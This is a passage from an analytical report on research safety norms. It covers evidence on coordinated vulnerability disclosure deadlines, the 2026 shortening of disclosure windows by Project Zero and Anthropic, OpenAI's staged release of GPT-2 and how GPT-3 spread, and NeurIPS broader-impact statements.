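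Asilomar may have had a better claim to success in teaching researchers to handle microbes safely, though few people have looked for it there. Researchers from other fields had been rushing into the work without this training, and according to Grace their methods shocked more experienced colleagues. The conference and the guidelines forced them to learn. Ordinary laboratory infections are much more common than new plagues, so a count of them before and after 1976 could have shown within a few years whether the training helped.

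## Vulnerability disclosure: a habit whose effects have been measured

Software flaws, like ordinary laboratory infections, are common enough to count. In 2025 the security team at Red Hat, which sells and supports a version of the Linux operating system, assessed 7,722 of them. Finders usually know the day they reported a flaw, and vendors, the companies that make the software, announce the day they fix it. Researchers have therefore measured some effects of coordinated disclosure, but they have much less evidence about machine learning's other safety habits.

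### How a deadline protects users

Suppose a researcher discovers that anyone can read a bank's customer files by typing a certain string of characters into its app. If she publishes this immediately, criminals can use it until the bank releases a patch, an update that fixes the flaw. If she tells only the bank and promises never to publish, the bank may put off the patch, because the work takes staff away from other tasks and no customer knows enough to complain. Coordinated disclosure is a compromise in which she tells the bank privately and waits for a fixed period before publishing. The bank has time to write and test a patch, and it knows that everyone will hear about the flaw when the period ends. Red Hat calls this period an embargo and says its main purpose is to protect customers.

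The best disclosure period depends partly on how likely someone else is to find the same flaw. If attackers have a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding it on any given day, there is a 91 per cent chance that they won't find it within 90 days. If the daily chance is 1 in 50, there is only a 16 per cent chance that they won't find it within 90 days, but a 55 per cent chance that they won't find it within 30.

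Publishing a flaw, though, guarantees that criminals can learn of it. If the bank needs 60 days to fix the flaw regardless of the deadline, a 30-day window gives every criminal a month to rob its customers. A shorter window therefore protects users mainly by making vendors work faster, and anyone who recommends one needs evidence that vendors respond to publicity.

### How AI laboratories took it over

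Machine learning researchers use coordinated disclosure for flaws in AI products, such as a chatbot that prints other users' messages when given a certain phrase. AI companies now also use it to report flaws in other people's software, which their models have become good at finding. Anthropic adopted the usual 90-day deadline for the flaws it reports. In 2025, Big Sleep, a joint project of Google DeepMind and Google's security team Project Zero, joined a trial described by Tim Willis of Project Zero. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, finders in the trial announce which product it affects and when the deadline expires, but give no technical details.

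OpenAI proposed a fuller procedure in October 2026. According to Zorz (2026), in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise*, the company based it on two months of work on serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many websites. Under the proposal, the maintainers of a piece of open-source software first confirm the flaw and build a fix with outside help, and AI models look for ways around the fix. Organisations that protect many users, such as hosting companies, then get an early warning, followed by governments and then a wider group of distributors and operators. Maintainers have the final say on who is warned early. Once the patch is out, those involved publish guidance and help people install it. OpenAI asked for advice on how long the early-warning period should last.

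The studies of disclosure mostly cover flaws that people found in ordinary software. They apply fairly directly when an AI company reports a flaw in a web browser, but less well when a clever prompt can mislead a chatbot, because the chatbot's maker may have no reliable fix within 90 days, or ever. Whether publishing AI research helps attackers is a separate question.

### Whether publicity makes vendors hurry

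The main study of vendors' behaviour is *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, by Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010). They combined records from SecurityFocus, a security website, and CERT, a coordination centre that receives reports of flaws and passes them to vendors. They analysed these with a hazard model, which estimates the chance that a vendor will release a patch at a given moment if it has not already done so, and how much that chance changes once the flaw is public. The model can also include flaws still unpatched when the data ended, which a simple average of patching times would have to leave out.

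Publishing a flaw raised the chance that the vendor would release a patch on any given day to nearly two and a half times its former level. If a vendor with a private report has a 1 per cent chance each day, it has a 60 per cent chance of releasing the patch within 90 days. Publication would raise the daily chance to about 2.4 per cent and the 90-day chance to 89 per cent. In an earlier version of the study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006) estimated that publishing a flaw at once brought the patch forward by almost 29 days.

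They also found that vendors patched severe flaws faster, that open-source vendors patched faster than others, and that vendors responded more slowly when CERT was not involved. In 2006 they suggested that CERT's close contact with vendors and its technical analysis might explain the last result. If so, vendors respond to good communication as well as to pressure.

The published flaws were not chosen at random, so publication may not have caused all of the difference. Some flaws may have become public because attackers were already using them, and the vendor would have hurried anyway. Arora and colleagues got consistent results from a second set of data, which makes the finding less likely to be a quirk of the first, but non-random publication could have skewed both sets.

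Derek Jones reanalysed Arora and colleagues' data, which cover 2001 to 2003, in *Does public disclosure of vulnerabilities improve vendor response?* (Shape of Code, 2016). When he plotted the patch times without adjustment, vendors took longer to patch publicly disclosed flaws than privately reported ones. He suspected that finders tend to report the most severe flaws privately and that vendors fix those first. He then fitted a hazard model that allowed for severity, year and type of vendor, and concluded that privately reported flaws took about 35 per cent longer to patch on average, which would agree with Arora and colleagues' finding.

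But his printed results seem to point the other way. In a model of this kind, a positive coefficient means a faster patch, and private reports have a positive coefficient on average. Severe flaws and open-source software also have positive coefficients, which fits Arora and colleagues' finding that vendors patch both faster. So unless Jones described his labels backwards, vendors patched privately reported flaws at a rate about 35 per cent higher than public ones. The difference also changed greatly over time. For a flaw of average severity, his coefficients imply that vendors patched private reports at about 2.8 times the rate of public ones in 2001, 1.4 times in 2002 and 0.7 times in 2003.

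Jones called the quality of his model "very poor" and part of the calculation "hand waving", so the published study deserves more weight. But his results make the factor of two and a half look less certain. The answer evidently depends a good deal on the year and on how the analyst accounts for severity.

### What attackers do with a published flaw

Mitra and Ransbotham (2015), in *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, compared attacks on fully disclosed flaws with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. After full disclosure, the first attack was likely to come sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets, but the total number of attacks did not change.

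Attacks that come earlier can do more damage, even if the total number doesn't change. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts on a flaw whether or not it is fully disclosed, and most users install the patch around day 40. An attempt on day 10 will usually succeed, while one on day 60 will usually fail. Full disclosure would avoid this harm only if it brought the patch forward by as much as the attacks.

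Mitra and Ransbotham also found that full disclosure made a bigger difference when finders were reporting many flaws. They suggested that attackers may choose busy periods because defenders are stretched. As in the study of vendors, disclosure methods were not assigned at random, and finders who publish everything may tend to find flaws that are easier to exploit.

Publicity therefore probably makes both vendors and attackers act faster. This supports a private period that eventually ends, but neither team compared a 90-day window with a 60-day one or measured the net effect on users.

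### Project Zero's figures

Project Zero looks for serious flaws in widely used software. Between 2019 and 2021, according to Ryan Schoen, the team reported 376 flaws under its 90-day deadline. Vendors fixed 351, or 93 per cent, and declined to fix 14. The other 11 were still open, eight of them past the deadline. Among the fixes that Schoen analysed by vendor, 84 per cent came within 90 days and another 10 per cent within a 14-day grace period. Vendors took an average of 52 days to fix a flaw in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier.

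These are good results, but it is hard to say how much the deadline contributed to them. The 80-day figure predates the detailed records, which give yearly averages of 67, 54 and 52 days. The deadline was 90 days throughout those three years, so a change in its length cannot explain the fall. Schoen suspects that vendors got used to deadlines as they became standard across the industry, and learned from one another. He also warns that the samples are small and that the team may simply have studied different products.

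A rough check using his breakdown by vendor indicates that the improvement did not come from a shift in the team's reports between Apple, Microsoft, Google, Linux and everyone else. With the same proportions as in 2019, the 2021 average would have been about 53 days. But "everyone else" covers more than 40 vendors and projects, and the team may well have picked different ones each year. That group's average fell from 63 days to 29, which accounts for about two-thirds of the overall improvement. For Apple, Microsoft, Google and Linux combined, with the proportions held constant, the average fell only from 68 days to 62.

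Project Zero also evaluated its own policy. Its staff chose the targets, set the deadline and recorded the results, and they work for Google, which received 60 of the 376 reports. The team published the underlying records, so outsiders can check its calculations. But it had no comparison group of similar flaws reported without a deadline, so outsiders can't tell what would have happened without one. Schoen acknowledges that vendors may treat the team's reports as special, both because it does publish at the deadline and because its reports are reliable. The first reason supports deadlines, but reliable reports might lead to fast repairs even without them.

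The figures also don't measure harm to users. If a vendor finishes a patch on day 52 and a user installs it on day 120, that user is exposed until day 120. In Schoen's data on three web browsers, developers took an average of nine days to put a fix in the public code, and then another 37 days to release a version that included it. For WebKit, the engine inside Apple's Safari, the second step took 61 days. During that time, an attacker could work out the flaw from the public code while nearly every user was still exposed to it.

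### How the rule changed in 2026

By the spring of 2026, AI models were finding large numbers of flaws. Red Hat assessed 712 in the first half of May, a rate of more than 17,000 a year. In *Dear Open Source Developers*, Josh Bressers (2026) pointed out that flaws now took little effort to find but still took a lot to fix, and that volunteers did much of the fixing on nights and weekends. His explanation of why people still kept nearly every flaw private at first describes an inherited norm: "It's just the way it's always been done, so we keep doing it."

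Bressers praised the maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, for asking people to report flaws of low and medium severity in public from the start. He argued that working in secret means doing without automatic tests and outside reviewers, and having to remember who knows what about each flaw. He admitted that his case for public reports was speculation based on experience.

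The maintainers of the Linux kernel went further for flaws that people find with AI. Reporters must now treat these flaws as public immediately, according to *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* (Rudra, 2026). The maintainers reason that several researchers tend to find such a flaw within a single day, so an embargo only delays the fix. Reporters post the fix publicly so that others can test it, but they send the code that triggers the flaw privately. The maintainers normally keep other flaws secret for no more than seven days.

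In November, Project Zero and Anthropic both announced shorter windows.

| Reports covered | Old window | New window |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero, almost all flaws | 90 days, plus 30 days for users to install a patch that arrives in time | 90 days with no extension; 60 days from 2 February 2027; 30 days from 3 January 2028 |
| Anthropic, flaws of high or critical severity | 90 days | 30 days from 1 January 2027 |
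| Anthropic, other flaws | 90 days | 45 days from 1 January 2027 |
| Anthropic, flaws that attackers are already using | 7 days | 7 days |

Both organisations gave much the same reason. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) explains that the old rules assumed people would write fixes at human speed and would rarely find the same flaw independently. Models can now help with fixes, and when one model finds a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too. For example, the security company Calif found one of the two PHP flaws with an OpenAI model, and another company, Wiz, independently found both.

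Project Zero also thinks attackers can now work backwards from a patch to the flaw so fast that it is reasonable to assume they need no time at all (Silvanovich, 2026, *Policy and Disclosure*). It has therefore dropped the extra 30 days it used to allow for installation. InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) reports a similar argument by Anil Madhavapeddy, who thinks that AI agents can build working attacks from small public clues. Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch, down from 45, before it releases full technical details, so it and Project Zero disagree on whether secrecy at that stage is useful.

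Silvanovich also argued, more practically, that a fixed date lets both sides automate the process. Her team now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it can no longer negotiate with the vendor over each one.

These reasons are plausible, but the two organisations supported them with general observations. Anthropic reported that rediscovery was becoming more common but gave no number. It could measure what share of the flaws it reports are also found by someone else within 30 days. If the share were 45%, the daily chance of rediscovery would be about 1 in 50, and most flaws would be found again long before day 90. If it were 3%, the daily chance would be about 1 in 1,000, and the old 90-day window would look much better. This measure would use other honest researchers as a proxy for attackers, because attackers' discoveries are much harder to count.

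### The vendors' worries and Red Hat's dissent

Before changing its rule, Project Zero consulted the vendors that receive most of its reports. According to Silvanovich, they worried most that shortening the deadline immediately would reveal to attackers flaws that vendors could not yet fix in time. They also feared that engineers would fix the flaws with the nearest deadlines before more dangerous ones, and that a vendor with no chance of meeting a deadline might stop trying. Project Zero responded by shortening the deadline in steps over more than a year.

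Its earlier figures suggest the worries are reasonable. Between 2019 and 2021, Microsoft took 83 days on average to fix a reported bug, Apple 69 and Google 44. Of the vendors with the most reports, only Linux averaged less than 30. But the browser developers needed only nine days to get a fix into the public code, so vendors may be able to save a lot of time by changing how they release updates.

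A disclosure deadline puts little pressure on anyone if the finder doesn't enforce it, and Anthropic's own backlog is an example. The company had still not published some reports of serious flaws after more than 90 days, and it has given the maintainers another 30. In *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs*, Zorz (2026) observed that these flaws had already outlasted a deadline three times as long.

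Anthropic accepts that shorter windows may be harder on maintainers. It promises to send a patch or other remedy where it can, and to agree on a manageable pace before sending one project a large batch of reports. It will also negotiate a longer period for systems that are hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. The new rules do not cover flaws that its models find but no human has checked, including those from its free scanning service. Zorz notes that Anthropic gave no deadline for these.

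Red Hat had already objected to the general direction in October. Fox (2026), in *Responsible disclosure in the age of Vulnpocalypse*, argued that the speed of AI cannot override a process that depends on people and trust. MuyLinux's Spanish-language article *La comunicación responsable en la era del “Vulnpocalypse”* (2026) spells out the same case. After someone finds a flaw, experts still have to confirm it, judge how much damage it could do, write a working fix and advise the people who run the software, and they can coordinate this only if they trust one another.

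Red Hat's experience with a flaw called Copy Fail supports this. The finders told the developers of the Linux kernel but not the companies that distribute Linux to customers. On 29 April 2026 one security company published a working attack, and Red Hat learned of it on the same day as the public. Red Hat released its first fixes five days later. By noon on 12 May, customers had opened 1,132 support cases. These cases measure work and alarm, not break-ins, and Red Hat described them in an article promoting a paid support service. But the basic complaint is fair. The kernel developers had a fix before the attack was published, but it did not protect customers who were waiting for Red Hat's version.

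Red Hat's dissent is mainly about whether the disclosure date should be negotiated, rather than the number of days. Red Hat says that its own policy is to prefer embargoes of less than 30 days, provided that the finder and the company agree on a realistic date. Project Zero wants to fix the date in advance so that nobody has to negotiate. Arora and colleagues found some support for both sides, since vendors hurried after publication and also responded faster when CERT was involved.

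### What the old record can still justify

In 2022 a defender of the 90-day window could have cited Project Zero's figures for the previous three years as evidence that the rule was working. Those figures come from a time when people could expect a flaw found by one person to stay secret for months. If this is no longer true, the old results give little support to a 90-day window in 2027. They also don't show that the window was ever a mistake or that 30 days will be better.

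The finding most likely to carry over is that vendors respond to publicity. Publicity can prompt a vendor that has been ignoring reports to start work, but a volunteer who already spends every evening on repairs can't do more. Mitra and Ransbotham's result about busy periods is another reason for caution, because finders now report more flaws than ever. If attackers still prefer busy periods, publishing unfixed flaws could do more damage than it used to.

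The argument from survival is weaker, because a norm's long survival doesn't show whether the conditions in which it lasted still hold. In October 2026, someone could have argued that the 90-day window must be doing some good because it had lasted for years. Within weeks, two prominent finders announced that they would drop it because the conditions in which it had lasted were gone.

The aim of protecting users stayed the same throughout the change. A researcher who valued the 90-day wait because it protected users had a reason to reconsider it as soon as vulnerabilities became harder to keep secret, but one who had learned only that responsible people wait 90 days did not. That researcher might have seen the shorter window as a decline in standards.

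The shared aim did not determine what the new rule should be. Anthropic will publish severe flaws sooner than mild ones, presumably because users have most to lose if attackers find a severe flaw first. The maintainers of curl do the reverse and keep only the more serious reports private. Project Zero ignores severity because, in its view, severity affects how much damage a flaw can do but not how likely attackers are to find it. All three policies are compatible with care for users, so choosing between them requires evidence about repairs and attacks.

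Honesty gives firmer guidance about how to change a rule. Space Rogue (2026), in *Your Embargo-Breaking Blog Post Isn't Security Research. It's Marketing Bullshit*, complained about a security company that published details of a serious flaw about six hours before the agreed time, before the vendor had released its patch. He described an embargo as an agreement between people trying to solve a problem before criminals can exploit it. Whatever the right length for an embargo, that company broke its word. Project Zero and Anthropic instead gave notice of their changes, and reports already open at Anthropic on 1 January will keep their old deadlines. As with Rawls's promises, people can argue for a different rule in future and still keep the agreements they have made.

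The changes could also produce better evidence. For most of 2027, Project Zero will allow vendors 60 days and Anthropic will allow them 30 or 45. If both report similar flaws to the same vendors, researchers could compare how fast patches arrive and how many flaws attackers exploit before they are patched. One finder could run a better test by randomly assigning its reports to different windows. A finder with several reports a week could do this easily, though it would have to tell vendors about the trial and exempt flaws that attackers were already using.

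### Cryptographic weaknesses that nobody can patch

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) issued a joint statement about a much harder case. While testing unreleased models, each company had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely about what to disclose and when. They did not name the affected encryption methods, and they are not publishing how or exactly when they found the weaknesses. They said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

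The usual procedure does not fit a case like this, because the weaknesses are in the mathematics and there is no single vendor to notify or patch to wait for. Users become safe only when the organisations they rely on switch to newer standards, which rest on different mathematics. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their switch to take several more years and now plan to finish it in the first half of 2027. A bank or hospital with old equipment may well need longer. If the companies published their methods after 30 days, most users would still depend on the old cryptography.

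The decision to withhold is therefore consistent with the shorter windows. In November, Anthropic could argue that publishing earlier would help users because vendors would fix their software sooner. Here the repair is too large to be finished in time, even under such a deadline. Anthropic has also been more open when it saw no danger to users. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described new attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a weakened form of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use.

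But secrecy may not last in this case either. Two companies found weaknesses within months of each other, though they did not make clear whether the weaknesses were the same. Both acknowledged that American laboratories are not alone in doing such research. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, who had written that week that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The chance that others will find the weaknesses is a strong reason to change systems quickly, but a weaker reason to publish the methods, because publication would give the discovery to everyone at once.

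The announcement itself may create some of the pressure that a deadline ordinarily does, because it gives organisations that had been putting off the change a reason to hurry. As in Project Zero's 2025 trial, the public learns that a problem exists but not how to exploit it. However, Project Zero named the product and said when it would publish. Anthropic and OpenAI did neither, perhaps because even limited details can reveal a flaw, as OpenAI had warned in October.

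The US government is also an unusual party to tell first because it gathers intelligence and might want to exploit a vulnerability, unlike a vendor, which has little use for one in its own product. Outsiders would find the arrangement easier to trust if they knew how long the government had the information before the public did, but they can't work that out because the companies don't disclose the dates of discovery.

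## Staged release and impact statements: what changed when research was held back or reviewed

When a laboratory holds back a model or a conference asks authors to think about harm, the effects are harder to measure than the number of days a vendor takes to fix a flaw. The evidence comes mostly from interviews, estimates of how quickly others copied the models, and authors' impact statements.

### GPT-2 in 2019

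OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019. The program was trained to predict the next word in a huge collection of internet text, so it could continue almost any passage. When OpenAI gave it two sentences about English-speaking unicorns in the Andes, it wrote about a fictional biologist from the University of La Paz who was exploring the mountains. People often needed several attempts to get a good passage.

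The largest version of GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights. OpenAI first released only the smallest version, with 124 million. According to OpenAI's follow-up six months later, it added a version with 355 million in May and one with 774 million in August. It released the full model in November.

OpenAI's stated reason was that people might use the model to produce deceptive, biased or abusive text in bulk. It also called the decision an experiment and admitted it might be wrong. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral dissertation based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, describes other motives. A senior OpenAI employee told him that the decision was partly symbolic, because laboratories needed to practise caution before more dangerous models arrived. OpenAI also wanted to speak before Google, which its staff expected to publish in the usual way. A Google team had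 just listed "generating realistic, long articles" among the exciting uses of a similar method.

In February, OpenAI seemed to be withholding the full model indefinitely. It adopted the term "staged release" in May and described the policy in a report, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019).

According to MIT Technology Review, some AI researchers thought OpenAI's decision to hold back the full GPT-2 model was a smart precaution, and others dismissed it as a publicity stunt. One critic mocked the idea that GPT-2 was dangerous because it had beaten the previous best score on a standard test by 0.8 points. Others were annoyed that journalists had tried the model before scientists had. Shevlane explains that OpenAI could hardly avoid the suspicion of hype, because a laboratory that warns of a new and dangerous ability is also claiming credit for a breakthrough,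 and researchers care a great deal about who gets credit.

### Who copied it and who held back

Staged release could work only if others able to build GPT-2 also kept their versions private. Shevlane puts the computing cost at roughly $25,000 to $50,000, which many groups could afford.

In late May a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI finished Grover, a similar model designed to write fake news. The team published the training code but gave the largest version of the model only to researchers who asked by email. Grover's lead author, Rowan Zellers, thought withholding such models was more dangerous than releasing them, because researchers couldn't develop defences against something they couldn't study.

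In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Germany, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2 and planned to release it. He had spent about 200 hours and some $43,000 worth of computing donated by Google on his copy, which turned out to be much weaker than the original. OpenAI's head of policy called him to explain the possible misuses, but Leahy still leaned towards release. He then spoke to a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies how to make very advanced AI safe. The researcher conceded that releasing GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm, but argued that laboratories should be able to take their time over a worrying model without others rushing past them. Leahy changed his mind immediately. As with the photograph researcher's paper, the argument for the general rule didn't depend on his model being dangerous.

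On 20 August OpenAI reported that it had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet publicly released a full-size model. Two days later, two graduate students at Brown University released one. Google had given them free computing worth about $500,000, though one of them told Shevlane that they had wasted most of it and that a patient person could have managed with less than $10,000. In September the software company Salesforce released a slightly larger model that users could steer more easily, for example by asking it to write like a forum for conspiracy theorists.

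Google had a commercial reason to help, because it was competing with the chipmaker NVIDIA and these projects showed that Google's chips were good for training large models. Yet in January 2020 Google's own researchers withheld a chatbot, citing safety and bias, and so followed a norm that another part of the company had helped to undermine.

### What the delay achieved

People could credit OpenAI's delay in releasing the full GPT-2 model with preventing misuse, giving researchers time to study the model, or setting a precedent. The evidence that it prevented misuse is weak. When OpenAI released the full model, it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but had found no cases of them doing so, and acknowledged that it couldn't be aware of every threat.

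That record concerns the smaller models, which anyone could already download. When researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's writing, the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the 774-million-parameter version scored 6.72. If nobody misused the smaller model, withholding one that was only slightly more convincing probably prevented little harm. If people did misuse it and OpenAI failed to notice, the monitoring couldn't show that the full model was safe to release. Either way, the monitoring gives little reason to think that the delay prevented harm.

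The delay was also short. Shevlane estimates that a malicious person had to wait about four to seven months to download something comparable to the full model, and he calls the staged release a partial success. Any misuse it prevented would have happened during those months.

There is better evidence that the delay gave people time to study the model. OpenAI shared the larger versions with four research groups. One of them, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadism. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the full model's text.

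OpenAI thought that figure too low for the detector to work alone. In August it had suggested that a practical system would probably need to be at least 99.9 per cent accurate. If 100 of 10,000 online posts are machine-written, a detector that is right 95 per cent of the time about both machines and people will catch 95 of them but also flag 495 posts written by humans, so about five out of six flags are wrong. At 99.9 per cent, it would wrongly flag about ten. The extra months therefore produced a useful warning that detection was difficult, but no reliable defence.

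Some of this research might have happened faster without the restriction. Most outsiders had to wait for the public releases, and in April an OpenAI employee warned a colleague that they were nowhere near having enough research to make good decisions. Zellers told Shevlane that his team built its own model because OpenAI's terms of access did not allow the research it wanted to do. The Brown students had also wanted to study GPT-2. By giving so few researchers access, OpenAI encouraged the copying that weakened its policy. The final two months of the restriction probably added little, since anyone could by then download a comparable model. OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give others a complete test case.

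The strongest evidence is that OpenAI's staged release set a precedent for other companies. Hugging Face, which strongly favoured open research, promised not to release a bigger model until OpenAI did. AI21, an Israeli company, thought OpenAI was exaggerating the danger but followed its schedule out of respect for colleagues who had thought hard about the issue. NVIDIA published the code for a model with 8.3 billion parameters but kept the trained model private, which an OpenAI employee attributed to fear of bad publicity. Microsoft withheld a model with 17 billion parameters.

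Other companies changed their behaviour, several of them without being convinced that GPT-2 was dangerous, as one would expect if the habit spreads because it looks responsible. Shevlane adds that companies have more control than universities over what their researchers publish, and employ policy staff who worry about such things. But those who went against the practice included a large company as well as two students.

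### GPT-3 and the price of a copy

GPT-3, which OpenAI described in a May 2020 paper, had 175 billion parameters, over 100 times as many as GPT-2. OpenAI took a different approach to releasing it, keeping the weights unpublished and running the model on its own computers. Users could send it text over the internet, and the company could monitor what they did and cut off anyone who broke its rules.

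According to Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, which examines nine models, Meta completed the first deliberate replication of GPT-3 in May 2022, 23 months after GPT-3's publication. Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied. DeepMind had trained a better model within seven months of GPT-3's publication, but it did not release the weights and held back its paper for about nine months. OpenAI had delayed the GPT-3 paper by about four months. Both delays seem to have been meant partly to postpone wide access.

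Because OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights, others had to wait 23 months for a copy, mainly because making one was so expensive. Rethink Priorities estimates that the computing for GPT-3's final training run cost about $12 million, with a plausible range of $5 million to $33 million. It identifies access to computing as the main obstacle, followed by expertise. GPT-2 cost a small fraction of that to reproduce, and its delay lasted only months. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but the comparison suggests that a laboratory gains more time by withholding an expensive model than a cheap one.

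The length of the delay also depended on other developers. Several companies trained models like GPT-3 before Meta did, but none made the weights widely available. If one had done so in 2021, the delay would have been considerably shorter. Copying GPT-3 also became cheaper during the delay. Meta's final training run cost about $1.7 million, partly because chips had improved and others had published software and methods.

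Rethink Priorities ranks publicity about GPT-3's abilities first among the things that sped up copying. A laboratory that announces an impressive model shows its rivals what is worth building, even if it keeps the model private. Rethink Priorities guesses that if OpenAI had not published the relevant papers, another developer would have needed about six months to make the same discoveries, though it could have taken anywhere from one to 18 months.

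All these estimates measure how fast the technology spread, not how much harm it did. A fraudster didn't need the weights if he could get the text he wanted through OpenAI's service without the company noticing. The delay postponed only use that nobody could monitor or stop. Rethink Priorities calculates that somebody who had the weights of such a model could generate 150 million words for about $240 in computing.

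### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Zellers and OpenAI disagreed about whether publishing a model would help more those who misuse it or those who guard against misuse. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) breaks this question into parts.

To judge how much publication helps attackers, Shevlane and Dafoe ask whether the attackers would have got the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it, a range of skill they call a "Goldilocks zone". A government with its own AI researchers could have trained something like GPT-2 without OpenAI's help, and a petty criminal who couldn't program might have had no use for it. A dishonest marketing firm with one good programmer would have gained a lot.

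Defenders may also already know what is published, or be unable to use it. Publication helps them more when many people will work on a defence, an effective one exists, and it is easy to spread. Software flaws generally meet these conditions. A patch usually removes the flaw completely, programmers can often write one within weeks, and many computers install it automatically. By contrast, in 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. Owners had no cheap remedy, because they would have had to replace their locks or give up master keys.

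Shevlane and Dafoe think that many misuses of AI resemble the locks more than the software. In one case, criminals used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. They exploited people's habit of recognising each other by voice, which no company can fix with an update. A detector might help, but somebody would have to run it on ordinary calls, which would reduce privacy somewhat and produce false alarms. Attackers can also use a detector to improve their fakes. When the Grover team removed every article that its detector caught, the remaining articles were harder to detect, unless the detector was retrained on many of them.

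Both sides in the GPT-2 debate borrowed their arguments from computer security. OpenAI called its policy an experiment in "responsible disclosure", an older name for coordinated disclosure. One of the Brown students objected that software researchers often wait only about a month, and Salesforce's chief scientist argued that defenders needed access to the tools, as they do in information security. All these comparisons rest on the assumption that a defence will follow. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore warn against applying security norms to AI research without examining them first. They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would make misuse worse on balance in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws would.

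Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They say researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make, which is close to Rawls's way of judging a rule. That seems right for choosing a norm, but a laboratory predicting what its own restraint will achieve has to consider what others will do, as OpenAI found in August 2019.

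The framework covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out benefits of publishing beyond security, such as faster scientific progress, so a bad result for security doesn't by itself mean that researchers should keep a paper secret. It also doesn't weight the factors, so Zellers, who trusted his detector, could use the same list as OpenAI and reach the opposite conclusion. The framework is mainly useful for identifying what researchers should measure, such as how well the detector works on a real website.

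### What authors wrote for NeurIPS

For its 2020 conference, NeurIPS required authors to include a statement on the work's ethical aspects and future consequences for society, both good and bad. The statement didn't count towards the page limit, and researchers with very theoretical papers could write that it was not applicable. The organisers said they wouldn't reject a paper solely because of its statement.

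*AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the proceedings. Half the statements had 138 words or fewer, and the average was 169 words, about seven sentences. About 10 per cent of authors effectively declined to write one, with 25 per cent declining in theory and 2 per cent in applied work. The rules made it easy for theorists to opt out, but three-quarters of them still wrote something.

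The statements were more positive than negative. Synonyms of "positive" appeared 4.6 times in the average statement and synonyms of "negative" 3.6 times. The count is crude, since an author who mentions a use in hospitals presumably means it as a benefit without using any such word. But *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) supports the finding with a thematic analysis of 300 randomly chosen statements. Some authors left out harms altogether, and one team wrote that "no one is put at disadvantage from this research". Others described benefits at length and ended with a brief warning, for example that armies might use the method.

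| Theme | Share of the 300 statements |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | 30% |
| Bias and fairness | 24% |
| Robustness and reliability | 21% |
| Privacy | 19% |
| Environment | 10% |
| Jobs and working life | 6% |
| Media and misinformation | 6% |

Efficiency, the most common theme, is mainly a technical virtue, and authors often didn't explain how it would affect anyone outside the field. Many were just as vague about harm. Nanayakkara and colleagues describe one paper's warning about "biases" in later systems, which could have meant either discrimination against people or statistical error. Some authors copied the conference's sample sentence, "This work does not present any foreseeable societal consequence."

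A few authors did much more. The longest statement, in the GPT-3 paper, was 4,337 words and discussed misuse, fairness and energy use. Some of that paper's authors had worked mainly on these questions, but most teams had no one who did. In a small survey of 50 researchers, most of whom had submitted papers to NeurIPS that year, the great majority had spent less than two hours on the statement. About one in six had asked someone outside the team for help.

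The statements were therefore mixed in their honesty about possible harm. It would be unfair to judge the whole idea by them, since this was the first year and authors had little guidance. Ashurst and colleagues also note that authors had few incentives to write good statements. A frank statement could even be risky, because the organisers had separately said they might reject papers on ethical grounds.

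Those ethical checks had more visible effects. Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues (2021), in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements*, report that reviewers could flag a paper, and that the organisers sent 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews to ethics advisers. The conference rejected four and accepted another seven on condition that the authors revised their statements or removed problematic data. Only removing data necessarily changes the research itself, because authors can revise a statement without changing the work it describes. But 13 papers is a tiny number for a conference that published 1,898.

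NeurIPS dropped the separate statement in 2021, after a survey of authors and discussions with the field. The organisers said authors wanted more guidance and flexibility. The checklist that replaced the statement included the question "Did you discuss any potential negative societal impacts of your work?" Authors could put the discussion anywhere in the paper, but it now counted towards the page limit. They got an extra page for this and the other new requirements.

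The checklist included questions specifically about harm, which addressed one fault of the impact statements. It also made the results harder to study, because researchers could no longer collect a labelled section from every paper. NeurIPS had used the original statements only once, so nobody could find out whether authors would have written better ones with practice, as supporters had hoped.

### Review before the money arrives

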